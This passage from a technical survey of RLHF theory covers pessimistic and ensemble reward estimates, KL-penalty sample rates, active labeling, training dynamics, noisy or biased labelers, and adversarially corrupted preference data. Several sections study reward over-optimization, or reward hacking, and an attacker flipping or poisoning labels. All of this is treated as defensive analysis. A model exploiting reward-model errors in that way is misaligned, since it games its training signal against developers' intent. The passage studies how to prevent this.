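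**A charge for poor coverage.** The χPO method of Huang and colleagues adds a χ²-divergence to the KL penalty. That divergence equals (C^π − 1)/2, where C^π is the average density ratio, so it charges directly for poor coverage. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the data, the error in a policy's value is at most

√(C^π) · ε ≤ βC^π/2 + ε²/(2β).

Subtracting βC^π/2 from the estimated value therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. This implements pessimism without searching over reward functions. A KL penalty is too weak to guarantee such a bound in general, because C^π can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence.

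**Ensembles.** Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a response less when they disagree about it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several versions of this idea from one principle. It treats each response's reward as a distribution that an adversary can distort to lower the reward, with a penalty of β per unit of KL divergence. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2β). At β = 1, a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 has an effective reward of 1.5, while one with mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.2 has 1.58. When the distribution is the ensemble's own set of rewards, the effective reward approaches their mean as β grows and their minimum as β approaches 0.

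The formula depends on an accurate estimate of σ. If five models err independently and each has an even chance of overrating a response, all five overrate it 3% of the time. If they make the same errors, this happens half the time, and taking the minimum doesn't help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that the members of real ensembles share many errors. Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement between language reward models was only weakly related to their error, partly because all the models started from the same pretrained one. Ensembles of models with different pretraining work better, but their members still have some failures in common. In theory, members can also share errors when the true reward lies outside the class, because they can all converge to the same wrong answer.

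*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds an ensemble of DPO policies trained on different parts of the data. Each policy's implied reward is known only up to a constant per prompt, so the method uses the remaining data to set each policy's average reward to 0 before taking the minimum across the ensemble. It doesn't need to train another policy on this minimum. By the formula for the penalised solution, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest rescaled probability that any member gives it.

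**Penalties for unfamiliar responses.** Two papers instead use a network to measure how unusual a response is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) computes its penalty from a compressed representation of the text. Assuming a linear reward on fixed features, it relates this penalty to pessimism over a confidence set. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Its method trains one network to predict another's outputs on typical responses, and lowers the score of any response on which the prediction is poor. The paper proves that this improves on plain best-of-N for linear and two-layer networks under idealised training, in a setting "not intended to represent a realistic model of language or reward modeling".

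## What the KL penalty and newly collected comparisons change

Pessimism limits the damage from reward errors by using conservative reward estimates for responses that the data cover poorly. The KL penalty limits it by keeping the policy random and close to the reference policy. For a fixed β, the penalised gap then shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

### Why small reward errors cost so little

From the derivation of the exact solution, the penalised value of a policy π on a prompt x is β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The penalised gap of a learned policy π̂ is therefore exactly β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*), averaged over prompts.

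Suppose π̂ is the exact solution for an estimated reward whose error is e(x, y). Then π̂ is proportional to π* · exp(e/β). Let π_t be proportional to π* · exp(te/β), so that it moves from π* at t = 0 to π̂ at t = 1, and let K(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(te/β) under π*. The first derivative of K is the mean of e/β under π_t, and the second derivative is its variance. The KL divergence equals K′(1) − K(1), which integration by parts turns into the integral of t · K″(t). On each prompt, then,

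gap = (1/β) · ∫₀¹ t · Var_{π_t}(e) dt ≈ Var_{π*}(e) / (2β).

The approximation holds when the errors are small compared with β. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt has no variance and does not make the learned policy worse.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives B, with reward 1, 10% of the time, and A, with reward 0, the rest. At β = 1, overrating B by 0.2 raises its probability from 23% to 27% and lowers the penalised value by 0.0038. Overrating it by 0.1 lowers the value by 0.0009, about a quarter as much. The penalised value changes smoothly and is flat at its maximum, so a small shift away from the best policy reduces it very little. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the best response. An error just large enough to reverse two responses then loses the whole difference between their rewards, so the loss can be proportional to the error.

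The squared error of the MLE shrinks like 1/n, so for a fixed β the penalised gap also shrinks like 1/n, and reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε². In online learning, gaps of order 1/t add up to a regret of order log T, whereas gaps of order 1/√t add up to √T. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to prove the 1/ε rate. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the log T regret without a coverage assumption, for an optimistic learner, which acts on the highest plausible rewards. The fast rates depend on the curvature of the penalty rather than on the KL divergence itself. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves fast regret rates for any strongly convex penalty, one that curves upwards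 by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

The variance in the formula is taken under policies between π* and π̂, so the data must still cover what those policies do. Zhao and colleagues achieve this by collecting comparisons in two stages. They first compare responses from the reference policy until the fitted reward is accurate to within about β on every response. The policy trained on that reward is then close enough to the best one that comparisons of its own responses cover the best policy well. Leaving out a common factor for the reward range and the size of the reward class, the two stages take on the order of

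D²/β² + 1/(βε)

comparisons. Here D² is the largest possible squared error on a single response relative to the average squared error under the reference policy. For linear rewards it can be as low as about d. If d = 4,096, β = 0.1 and the hidden constants are equal, the first term is about 410,000, and the second overtakes it only when ε falls below 0.000024. At realistic accuracies, most of the cost comes from the first stage, which doesn't depend on ε.

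### Why β must shrink with ε

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For β below 1/4 and small ε, any method needs on some problem at least a constant times the smaller of

(log N)/(βε) and (log N)/ε²

comparisons, where N is the covering number of the reward class. The first expression is smaller only if ε is below β, so the penalty helps only when the learner wants a gap smaller than β.

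A developer who cares only about the true reward must reduce β as the target gap shrinks. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1.28β. Even when the rewards are known exactly, the best penalised policy gives the worse response 22% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.28β below the maximum. With many inferior responses, the loss can be several times β. Guaranteeing an unpenalised gap of ε therefore requires β to be at most a constant times ε, which turns 1/(βε) back into 1/ε².

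The value of the fast rate depends on why the developer uses the KL penalty. If staying near the reference policy preserves abilities that the reward does not measure, the penalised value is a sensible goal and the fast rate is a real reduction in the data needed. If the penalty is only a safeguard against a faulty reward model, the fast rate describes convergence towards a policy that the developer would abandon if they knew the true reward.

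### Greedy sampling

Most methods with such guarantees build confidence sets and then act on optimistic or pessimistic rewards. Wu and colleagues prove that the fitted reward is enough by itself. They call their method greedy sampling, but it differs from the greedy policy of the previous section, which always gives the highest-scoring response. Each round of the online version has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
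2. Ask a labeler which response is better.
3. Refit the reward by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
4. Make the exact penalised solution for that reward the new policy.

The offline version fits the reward once, to existing data, and then takes the penalised solution.

This works because the penalty restricts which policies the learner has to consider. With rewards between 0 and 1, every candidate gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. No candidate ever abandons a response completely, so the learner keeps exploring without a bonus for doing so. The candidates also cannot favour a response that the reference policy almost never gives, so comparisons of reference responses cover them all. The formula for the gap then yields

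gap ≤ e^(1/β) / (2β) · Var_ref(e),

where Var_ref is the variance under the reference policy. It equals half the mean squared error in the reward difference between two reference responses, which is what the MLE keeps small.

The four-response example, in which the greedy policy failed at every sample size, is consistent with this. The best response in that example never appeared in the data. A reference policy that produced such data would almost never give that response, and neither would the best penalised policy, so missing it would barely reduce the penalised value.

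The price is the exponential factor. With N candidate rewards and both compared responses drawn from the reference policy, the offline theorem requires

n ≥ (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ) / ε.

For 1,000 candidates, δ = 5% and ε = 0.01, this is about 119,000 comparisons at β = 1 and 78 trillion at β = 0.1. (The simpler bound above suggests that e^(1/β) would do in place of e^(2/β).)

The online regret bound is proportional to e^(1/β) · log(NT/δ) times the eluder dimension, which measures how often candidate reward functions that agree on the old comparisons can still disagree on a new one. For linear rewards this dimension grows like d log T, so the bound grows like (log T)² rather than log T. Both theorems assume realizability and that each round's optimisation problem is solved exactly. Wu and colleagues prove similar rates for preferences that do not come from any reward. Their target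 is a policy that no other policy beats under the penalised objective.

In their simulations, with six possible responses and β = 1, greedy sampling accumulated only slightly more regret than optimistic methods. At β = 1 the factor e^(1/β) is just 2.7, so the simulations are weak evidence about how greedy sampling performs when β is small.

### New comparisons when rewards differ widely

Newly collected comparisons help because labelers can correct the reward model on the new responses that training shifts the policy towards. But sampling from the current policy explores only passively, so a response with probability one in a million will take about a million draws to appear. Methods with active exploration add optimism to the fit, so that among rewards that explain the data about equally well, the learner favors one that predicts a high value. This is the opposite of pessimism, and it suits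 online learning because when the predicted value is too high, the learner gets the comparisons that correct the error.

Large reward differences remain a problem, because near-certain choices carry little information. Wu and colleagues' method draws every second response from the reference policy, which is harmless when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues address the general case with an algorithm called SE-POPO. It changes two things:

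- The optimism bonus rewards a high probability of beating a fixed opponent, called the sampler, instead of a high reward. The learner therefore never has to measure a large reward difference precisely.
- After each block of rounds, the policy learned in that block becomes the new sampler.

Suppose rewards span a range of R = 10 and the sampler's reward starts 10 below that of the best response. The best response beats the sampler almost always, so a policy that competes well with the best response must beat the sampler clearly. A response that beats the sampler 73% of the time has a reward higher by 1. Repeating the block about R times brings the sampler close to the best policy. If a response's reward exceeds the sampler's by at most 1, its shortfall in reward from the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in the probability of beating the sampler, with no exponential factor.

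SE-POPO's sample complexity is of order d · R⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε², up to logarithmic factors. The regret bound for XPO, an earlier optimistic method, contains R · e^(2R), which becomes R² · e^(4R) in sample complexity. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000 and R² · e^(4R) is about 12 billion. At R = 10, they are 10 million and about 2 × 10¹⁹.

The theorem does not combine this with the fast rate. It bounds the unpenalised gap, requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, and keeps the 1/ε² dependence. It also assumes that the choice probability itself is linear in d features of the pair, although an appendix extends the result to more general classes.

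Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model in place of labelers. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO reached a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO and 72.4% for iterative DPO, which explores only passively. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rates were 40.1%, 38.2% and 36.1%, respectively. The tested version of SE-POPO omits part of the bonus because sampling from the model during each update was too slow.

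A separate comparison, more directly relevant to the theory, varied the source of the second response in iterative DPO. Drawing it from the initial model instead of the current policy lowered the final win rate against the initial model only from 91.2% to 89.4%, but the average reward improved much less between the second and third rounds. (The results table appears to swap the two final rewards, judging by the text and the main results.) A policy can thus win about 90% of comparisons against a weak opponent while learning little about how to improve further.

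### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also need fewer labels by choosing which existing pairs to label. Standard designs pick the pairs whose reward differences are most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, observe that a pair needs no more labels if its reward difference is certain to be positive, even when the size of that difference is very uncertain. They aim to rank every pair in a pool correctly with probability at least 1 − δ.

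They prove the first bound for this problem that depends on the particular pool instead of the worst case. Its leading term is proportional to

ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z / (z · θ*)².

Here z is a pair's feature difference, λ gives the share of labels that each pair receives, and H(λ) is the information those labels provide. The ratio is the variance of the estimated reward difference divided by the square of the true difference, so the hardest pairs are near-ties about which labels on other pairs provide little information. A lower bound shows that when reward differences are bounded, no method can improve on this term by more than a constant factor, which is about 19 for differences up to 5 and grows exponentially with the maximum difference.

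Zhao and Jun also propose a simple rule that labels the pair with the largest confidence width minus the size of the estimated reward difference. In their example, d pairs each depend on a separate feature, and all have a reward difference of 1 except one, which has a difference of ε. The standard rule spreads labels evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the new rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

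The general algorithm needs far more labels. Its initial warm-up grows like d², and with the paper's constants it takes more than 20 billion labels at d = 4,096. The algorithm's goal also differs from that of RLHF. It collects the most labels on pairs of nearly equal responses, although confusing these barely hurts a policy. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all responses well, not just find the best, but they do not determine how better ranking affects the trained policy.

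### Reusing imperfect reward models

Developers often have other sources of guidance, such as a reward model for a related task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, show that the KL penalty makes such sources easier to use. Let C be the average density ratio of the best penalised policy relative to a policy π that supplies data. For rewards between 0 and R, they prove that

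C ≤ 1 + κ · gap(π)/β, where κ is of order e^(2R/β).

A policy with a small penalised gap therefore also covers the best policy, so the learner can select a source by its value alone. Without the penalty, a small gap does not guarantee coverage. If two responses are almost equally good, a policy that always gives the second has almost no gap but never produces the first. At R = β = 1, κ is 9.3, and a policy with a gap of 0.1 has a C of at most 1.9. At β = 0.1, the bound for the same gap is about 485 million, which is too large to be useful.

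Their algorithm alternates between ordinary online learning and collecting data with the most promising source. An offline method also learns a policy from all the comparisons so far, and the algorithm adds this policy to the sources because it keeps improving while the others stay fixed. With W imperfect reward models, the best of which leads to a policy with gap Δ, the sources help mostly in the first W²/Δ² rounds. For W = 4 and Δ = 0.1, that is 1,600 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

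After enough rounds, the regret grows like √T and depends at most logarithmically on the number of responses and the complexity of the policy class. This is a worse rate than log T, but the log T bounds above grow with the eluder dimension. Huang, Li and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation and picks the source with the highest win rate against the current policy. They report that it helped on a summarisation task with an 80-million-parameter model, where another reward model simulated the labelers.

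### What gradient training reaches

The guarantees above assume that training finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, but a limited number of gradient steps can end far from that optimum even if the reward is perfect.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* analyses the training itself. Its 1/√n bound under feature coverage, where n is the number of training prompts, relies on algorithmic stability. If replacing one training prompt barely changes the learned policy's value on any prompt, then performance on the training prompts is a good guide to performance on new ones. After T steps of gradient ascent, the bound is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2), or T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) if each step uses one random prompt. The two terms are equal after n² steps in the first case and n⁴ in the second. For InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts, that would be about 960 million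 steps and nearly 10¹⁸ steps, respectively.

The paper's assumptions imply much better rates. It sets β to 1 and uses policies proportional to π_ref · exp(θ · φ). The gradient is then V(θ* − θ), where V is the feature covariance from the coverage condition. When the gradient is zero, θ* − θ lies in directions that V does not cover. By the coverage condition, every feature vector has a component of at most order 1/n in those directions, so the error in the policy's implied reward is also at most order 1/n. The quadratic formula then gives a gap of order 1/n². For gradient ascent, the same reasoning gives 1/T + 1/n² if the smallest positive eigenvalue of V stays bounded away from 0. These rates include no error from comparisons because the learner sees the true rewards.

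They also depend on that eigenvalue, which can be tiny. Suppose the better of two responses has reward 1, the other has reward 0, and β = 0.05. If the better response starts with a probability of one in a million, the exact solution raises that to 99.8%. When each response has its own adjustable score, gradient ascent with very small steps needs more than 500,000 units of training time to reach 50%. Starting from 10%, it needs about 7 units. The policy almost never gives the better response at first, so a slight rise in that response's probability hardly changes the average reward.

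*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generalises this using reward variance, the variance of the reward model's scores across the initial policy's responses to a prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the average reward needs time at least of order (reward variance)^(−1/3) to rise by a fixed amount. The result applies to any language model that chooses tokens through a softmax, and assumes training with exact gradients and very small steps. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

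A perfectly accurate reward model, meaning one that ranks every pair of responses correctly, can still give all likely responses nearly the same score. For policies with a separate adjustable score for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow to raise the true reward. Training with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores a single good response far above the rest. They also prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate model is always optimal, because only the order of the scores matters.

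To test this, they fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the initial policy and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. A sixth model was the true reward with its scores compressed but their order unchanged. They put all rewards on a common scale.

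| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and overall accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations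 come from six reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general.

The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several language models, training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not increase the true reward the most.

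The theorems guarantee a small reward error, which is a stronger property than ranking accuracy. A reward model with small errors in reward differences would have nearly the same variance as the true reward, so its rewards could not be squeezed together in this way. But the true reward had lower variance here than all five learned models, so even a perfect estimate can be slow to train on.

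## Labelers who share a goal but make errors

The theorems so far assume that one labeler produced the dataset, but developers usually hire many. In the mildest case, all the labelers share a single true reward and each reports it imperfectly. Whether extra labelers help then depends on the kind of errors they make.

### What averaging removes

The Bradley–Terry model already includes random noise in labels. When two responses differ in reward by 1, each labeler picks the better one with probability 73%. Among 25 independent labelers, the share who pick it has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with 44 for a single label. Averaging M labels divides the variance by M, so the random error in this share approaches zero as M grows.

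Labelers can also differ in how reliably they pick the better response. Labeler m picks it with probability σ(η_m · Δ), where Δ is the reward difference and η_m is the labeler's sharpness, which is near 0 for someone who guesses. If everyone judges every pair, the better response still wins more often, but pooling the labels distorts the estimated reward differences. Suppose half the labelers have a sharpness of 1 and the other half guess. Differences of 1 and 4 are then estimated as 0.47 and 1.05, so the larger appears to be about twice the smaller instead of four times.

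If labelers judge different pairs, pooling their labels can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the true reward of A is 1 higher than that of B, and the reward of C is 2 higher than that of B. A labeler with a sharpness of 1 compares A with B, and one with a sharpness of 0.25 compares C with B. A pooled fit estimates A's advantage over B as 1 and C's as 0.5, so it ranks A above C however many labels each person gives. A developer who records who gave each label can fit every labeler's sharpness along with the reward, up to a common scale, but only if the labelers judge some of the same pairs. Otherwise the developer cannot tell whether the second labeler is careless or C is only slightly better than B.

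Persistent bias is a tendency to err in the same direction. If two responses are equally good but every labeler picks the longer one 60% of the time, the average approaches 60% as M grows, and the fitted reward difference approaches 0.41. Averaging cancels biases only to the extent that labelers err in opposite directions.

### A regret bound for several imperfect labelers

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put noise and bias into one theorem. In each of T rounds, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from a fixed reference policy. M labelers, who may be people or automated judges, each say which is better. Their labels are independent given the pair. Let p*_t be the probability that an ideal labeler prefers the current policy's response in round t, and let p_m,t be the same probability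 for labeler m. The assumption is that for every labeler

Σ_t |p_m,t − p*_t| ≤ ω.

The deviations can depend on what has happened so far, and they can be spread out or concentrated in a few rounds. The bound must hold whatever responses the learner chooses to compare. Regret here is measured in win probability instead of reward. Each round adds the best policy's probability of beating the reference policy minus the learner's, as judged by the ideal labeler, so the total over T rounds can't exceed T.

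For linear rewards with d features, Shi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret is at most of order

d√(T/M) + dω,

up to logarithmic factors. This holds when the learner knows how its actions change the situation, as it does when it writes text. If the learner must also discover this, the bound gains a term of order √T that does not shrink with M, because extra labels reveal nothing more about the environment.

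Ignoring constants and d, the statistical term √(T/M) is 20 when T = 10,000 and M = 25, compared with 100 for a single labeler. Going from one labeler to 25 lowers the total from 105 to 25 if ω = 5, but only from 600 to 520 if ω = 500. With 25 labelers, the two terms are equal at ω = 20, an average deviation of 0.2 percentage points per round. A bias of fixed size makes ω grow in proportion to T, so it eventually outweighs any gain from pooling.

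The theorem also treats differences in sharpness as bias. At a reward difference of 1, a labeler with sharpness 0.5 picks the better response 62% of the time instead of 73%. Over 10,000 such rounds, this adds up to a deviation of about 1,090, even though the labeler is more likely to pick the better response than the worse one in every round.

Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of the larger of √(T/M) and ω. Each part has its own construction:

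- **Perfect labelers.** One of several actions beats the reference slightly more than half the time, and the others tie with it. The advantage is just too small to detect with M labels per round, so the learner often picks a wrong action.
- **Uninformative labelers.** An ideal labeler would prefer one of two actions with probability 1/2 + ω/T, but the actual labelers toss fair coins. Each stays within the budget ω, and the learner has no way to tell which action is better. On average it chooses wrongly in half the rounds and loses ω/2 in total.

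With T = 10,000 and ω = 500, the coin-tossing labelers add 250 to the regret. The upper and lower bounds depend on T, M and ω in the same way, but differ in how they depend on d. For d = 4,096, the upper bound's statistical term alone is about 82,000, far above the maximum possible regret of 10,000. The theorem describes how the number of labelers trades off against their bias, but it doesn't give a usable regret estimate for a language model.

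### Why naive pooling can fail

A natural alternative is to pool all labels with equal weight and treat any deviation from the ideal as random noise. Shi and colleagues state that an optimistic learner that does this can have regret of order ω√T, up to the maximum of T. They don't construct a case where this happens, but cite earlier work on bandits for the decisive step of the proof. One of the cited papers, *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), derives this rate as an upper bound for equally weighted regression, which doesn't show that the method's regret ever gets that high.

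Early errors shared by all labelers can make the learner permanently abandon the better response. Suppose an ideal labeler prefers response A to the reference 75% of the time and response B 50% of the time. In the first 24 rounds in which the learner tries A, all 25 labelers misread the guidelines and prefer A only 25% of the time. With 600 labels on A, the learner allows a margin of 12 percentage points for noise. Even if chance raised the observed win rate by 12 points, adding the margin would put the highest plausible value for A just under 50%. The learner switches to B and never returns to A, although the labelers now understand the guidelines.

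Each labeler has deviated by only 24 × 0.5 = 12, but the learner loses about 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. Pooling made the learner confident sooner but no more accurate. With a single labeler, the same trap would take about 590 rounds of misjudged labels.

### How reweighting limits the damage

The learner can account for labeling errors by adding ω to the radius of its confidence set, but with equal weights this increases the regret bound substantially. A label can shift the estimate a lot if its pair differs in a direction that earlier comparisons hardly covered, so the radius must grow from about √(d/M) to √(d/M) + ω. The regret bound multiplies the radius by about √(dT), which produces the ω√T term.

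He and colleagues' solution, for learners who observe rewards directly, is to give less weight to observations in poorly covered directions. Adapted to comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Measure the uncertainty u_t of each new pair as √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z), where z is its feature difference and Σ is the weighted sum of zzᵀ over earlier pairs plus a small multiple of the identity.
2. Give the pair the weight w_t = min(1, α/u_t). A deviation of size c can then shift the estimate by at most αc, and all deviations together by at most αω.
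3. Set α to √(d/M)/ω, so that bias shifts the estimate by no more than √(d/M), about as much as noise does.

Reducing the weights slows learning from uncertain pairs. But each such pair still reduces the remaining uncertainty, so the sum of w_t · u_t² over all rounds is at most of order d log T. In rounds with reduced weight, w_t · u_t² equals α · u_t, so the sum of u_t over those rounds is at most of order (d log T)/α. Multiplying this by the radius √(d/M) shows that the bias adds at most order dω log T to the regret, with no factor of √T.

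Shi and colleagues use a more general measure of uncertainty, based on how much the rewards that still fit the data differ on a pair. Their method gives all M labels on a pair the same weight, so it does not identify unreliable labelers. Their proof averages the labels and uses only the deviation of that average, so one labeler with a total deviation of 500 among 24 perfect ones counts as a deviation of 20.

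The method also needs an upper limit on ω in advance. Shi and colleagues suggest √(T/M), which preserves the gain from pooling whenever the true ω is no larger. If ω exceeds the chosen limit, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret is at most T. Similarly, He and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an algorithm that is nearly optimal with clean data cannot guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T once the total corruption reaches about √T.

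*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) had earlier applied this kind of weighting to comparisons from a single source, where an adversary can flip up to C labels. The adversary sees each pair and its true label before deciding whether to flip it. The regret, now measured in reward, is of order (d√T + dC)/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. For the logistic link, a refined method removes the 1/κ factor from the √T term but not from the C term.

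Flipped labels do the most harm when labelers would otherwise almost always choose the same response. If 1% of labels are flipped at random, an estimated reward difference of 1 falls to 0.98, while a difference of 5 falls to 4.1. Shi and colleagues' bound has no factor of 1/κ because it measures regret in win probability. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses similar weights for a learner that optimizes for its worst outcomes instead of its average outcome.

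### Corrupted labels in a fixed dataset

With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot collect new comparisons to correct an early mistake. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker inspects the data and changes a fraction ε of it, including responses as well as labels. Its main tool is a trimmed MLE, which drops the fraction ε of comparisons that fit worst. The algorithm alternates between choosing which comparisons to keep and refitting the reward to them.

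Trimming also removes uncorrupted labels. Suppose the data are clean, the true difference is 1, and the learner trims the 5% of comparisons that fit worst. These are all reversals, so the estimate rises to 1.2.

The suboptimality gap depends on coverage. The figures below leave out constants, dimension and episode length. They apply when there is enough data that corruption is the main source of error.

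| What the data cover | Order of the gap | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| The target policy, by a generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| The target policy, by a relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Full coverage gives a rate that is nearly linear in ε, but at ε = 1% it is hardly better than √ε. The √ε rate arises because corruption can change the average log-likelihood by order ε, and log-likelihood depends on the square of the reward error. The ε^(1/4) rate comes from the algorithm, which has to estimate gradients from approximate policy values.

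More comparisons do not reduce these gaps, because the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the data. The same is true online, where an average deviation of ω/T per round causes average regret of at least that order. But the online bound is linear in the average deviation and requires no coverage assumption, because the learner chooses what to compare.

Later work extends the offline results. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, combine corruption with local differential privacy, which randomises each label before the developer sees it. They prove that corruption after this step is harder to handle than corruption before it. If the privacy step flips a quarter of the labels, the learner has to double the amount by which the observed preference for a response exceeds 50% to recover the original preference, and this also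 doubles the effect of any later corruption. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, obtain a similar dependence on ε for games in which each player has a separate reward.

Random errors do much less damage than an attack. Randomly swapping fewer than 50% of labels shrinks reward differences without changing which response wins more often. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested random swaps in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. The average reward difference between preferred and rejected responses halved at 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. Under the Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data, the difference should halve at 25% for near-ties and at 15% for a true difference of 3. The smaller model's result therefore fits the theory, while the larger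 model was more robust than the theory predicts. At 50%, the labels contained no information, but the model's scores still rose with response length.

### What agreement rates can show

A high agreement rate is not evidence that labelers are accurate, because shared bias also raises agreement. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. Independent labelers would agree about that often if each picked the better response 84% of the time, but also if the responses were equally good and each labeler picked the longer one 84% of the time.

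Asking the same labeler twice shows how much of their behaviour is stable. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures this in two existing datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, labelers rated 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, and their two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the figure was 36% of 673 pairs. However, more than half of those pairs were prompts that should have received different ratings. Among pairs that differed only in wording, 29% had scores more than 15 points apart.

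Some of the reversals were extreme. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. These are ratings rather than comparisons, though, and a labeler whose use of the scale changes might still compare two responses consistently.

### When no stable preference exists

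Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels do not express a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot, based on whatever the question's wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labelers probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are concerned about value judgements, such as whether a response is harmful or politically neutral.

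Ghafouri and colleagues also find evidence that inconsistency skews harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of labelers gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a labeler who rates everything 100 counts as perfectly consistent, and removing labelers at random would also change some close verdicts. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

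One reply is that a richer choice model can account for these problems, for instance by giving each labeler a separate sharpness. This works for people who answer at random, because their estimated sharpness is close to 0 and their labels hardly affect the reward. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that a labeler with no opinion and one whose opinion depends on the wording need different treatment. Wording effects are harder to account for because they are systematic and the dataset may not record what caused them.

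Such effects undermine the premise of one true reward. Suppose labelers prefer A to B 70% of the time under one version of the instructions and 40% under another. If each version supplies half the data, A wins 55% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If the first version supplies only a quarter of the data, A wins 47.5% and B gets the higher reward. More labels make either estimate more precise, but neither measures a preference that is independent of the instructions.

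Shi and colleagues' theorem still applies once the developer decides which version defines the ideal labeler. If the first version does and the labels come from the second, each labeler deviates by 0.3 per round on this pair, so ω would be 3,000 over 10,000 rounds.

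## What a single reward model learns when labelers disagree

Even when labelers disagree because they want different things, developers usually pool their labels and fit one reward model. With enough data, that model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

### Why a mixed group breaks the Bradley–Terry model

Suppose 60% of labelers give responses A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 40% give them 0, 2 and 1. Every labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model. A randomly drawn labeler then prefers A to B 49% of the time, B to C 73% of the time and A to C 64% of the time.

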